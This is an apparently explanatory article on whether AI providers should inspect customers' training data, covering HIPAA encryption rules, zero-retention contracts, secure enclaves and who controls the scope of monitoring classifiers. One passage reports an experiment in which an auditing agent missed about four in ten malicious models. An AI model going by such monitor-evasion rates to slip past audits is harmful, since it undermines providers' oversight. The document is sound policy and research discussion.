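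In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA has traditionally required hospitals to encrypt records or document why they don't. In January 2025, the health department proposed making encryption mandatory with few exceptions. Under the department's guidance, a hospital still needs a HIPAA contract with a cloud company even if the company stores only encrypted records and has no key.

HIPAA doesn't require patient data to be unreadable to the provider. OpenAI lets customers with a signed healthcare agreement process patient data through some of its services even when it retains the data.

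### Where the sides part

People disagree about how much harm a provider prevents by reading the data. In experiments by Egler's team, access to the training examples helped the auditing agent, but the agent still missed about four in ten malicious models.

The answer also depends on the type of harm. Images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, so testing the finished model cannot replace finding the files. If a model helps people commit fraud, the damage comes later, when the provider may be able to detect it from the model's answers. Someone could therefore reasonably support matching files against a list of known illegal images and oppose reading anything else.

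The sides also disagree about whether a check can be kept to its original purpose. Abelson and colleagues expect pressure to widen it, and recent contracts allow this. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag if OpenAI judges this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

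A TEE can fix the scope of the provider's check for one job, but the provider can still demand a broader check for the next. A client that depends on a closed model may have to agree.

This leaves the question of who should have the power to change the check. Anthropic redesigned its monitoring after consulting more than 100 customers, and says it spoke with a quarter of the 100 largest US companies and all of the country's systemically important banks. Customers of that size can negotiate, but a small clinic probably can't. Giving every client a veto would go too far, since a malicious client could block an improvement meant to catch it.

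One possible compromise would let a provider quickly update a classifier to catch new examples of a harm it already covers, but require approval from an independent body to add a new category of harm. The body's reviewers would still have to test each update, because they can't tell from a classifier's weights what it has learned to flag.
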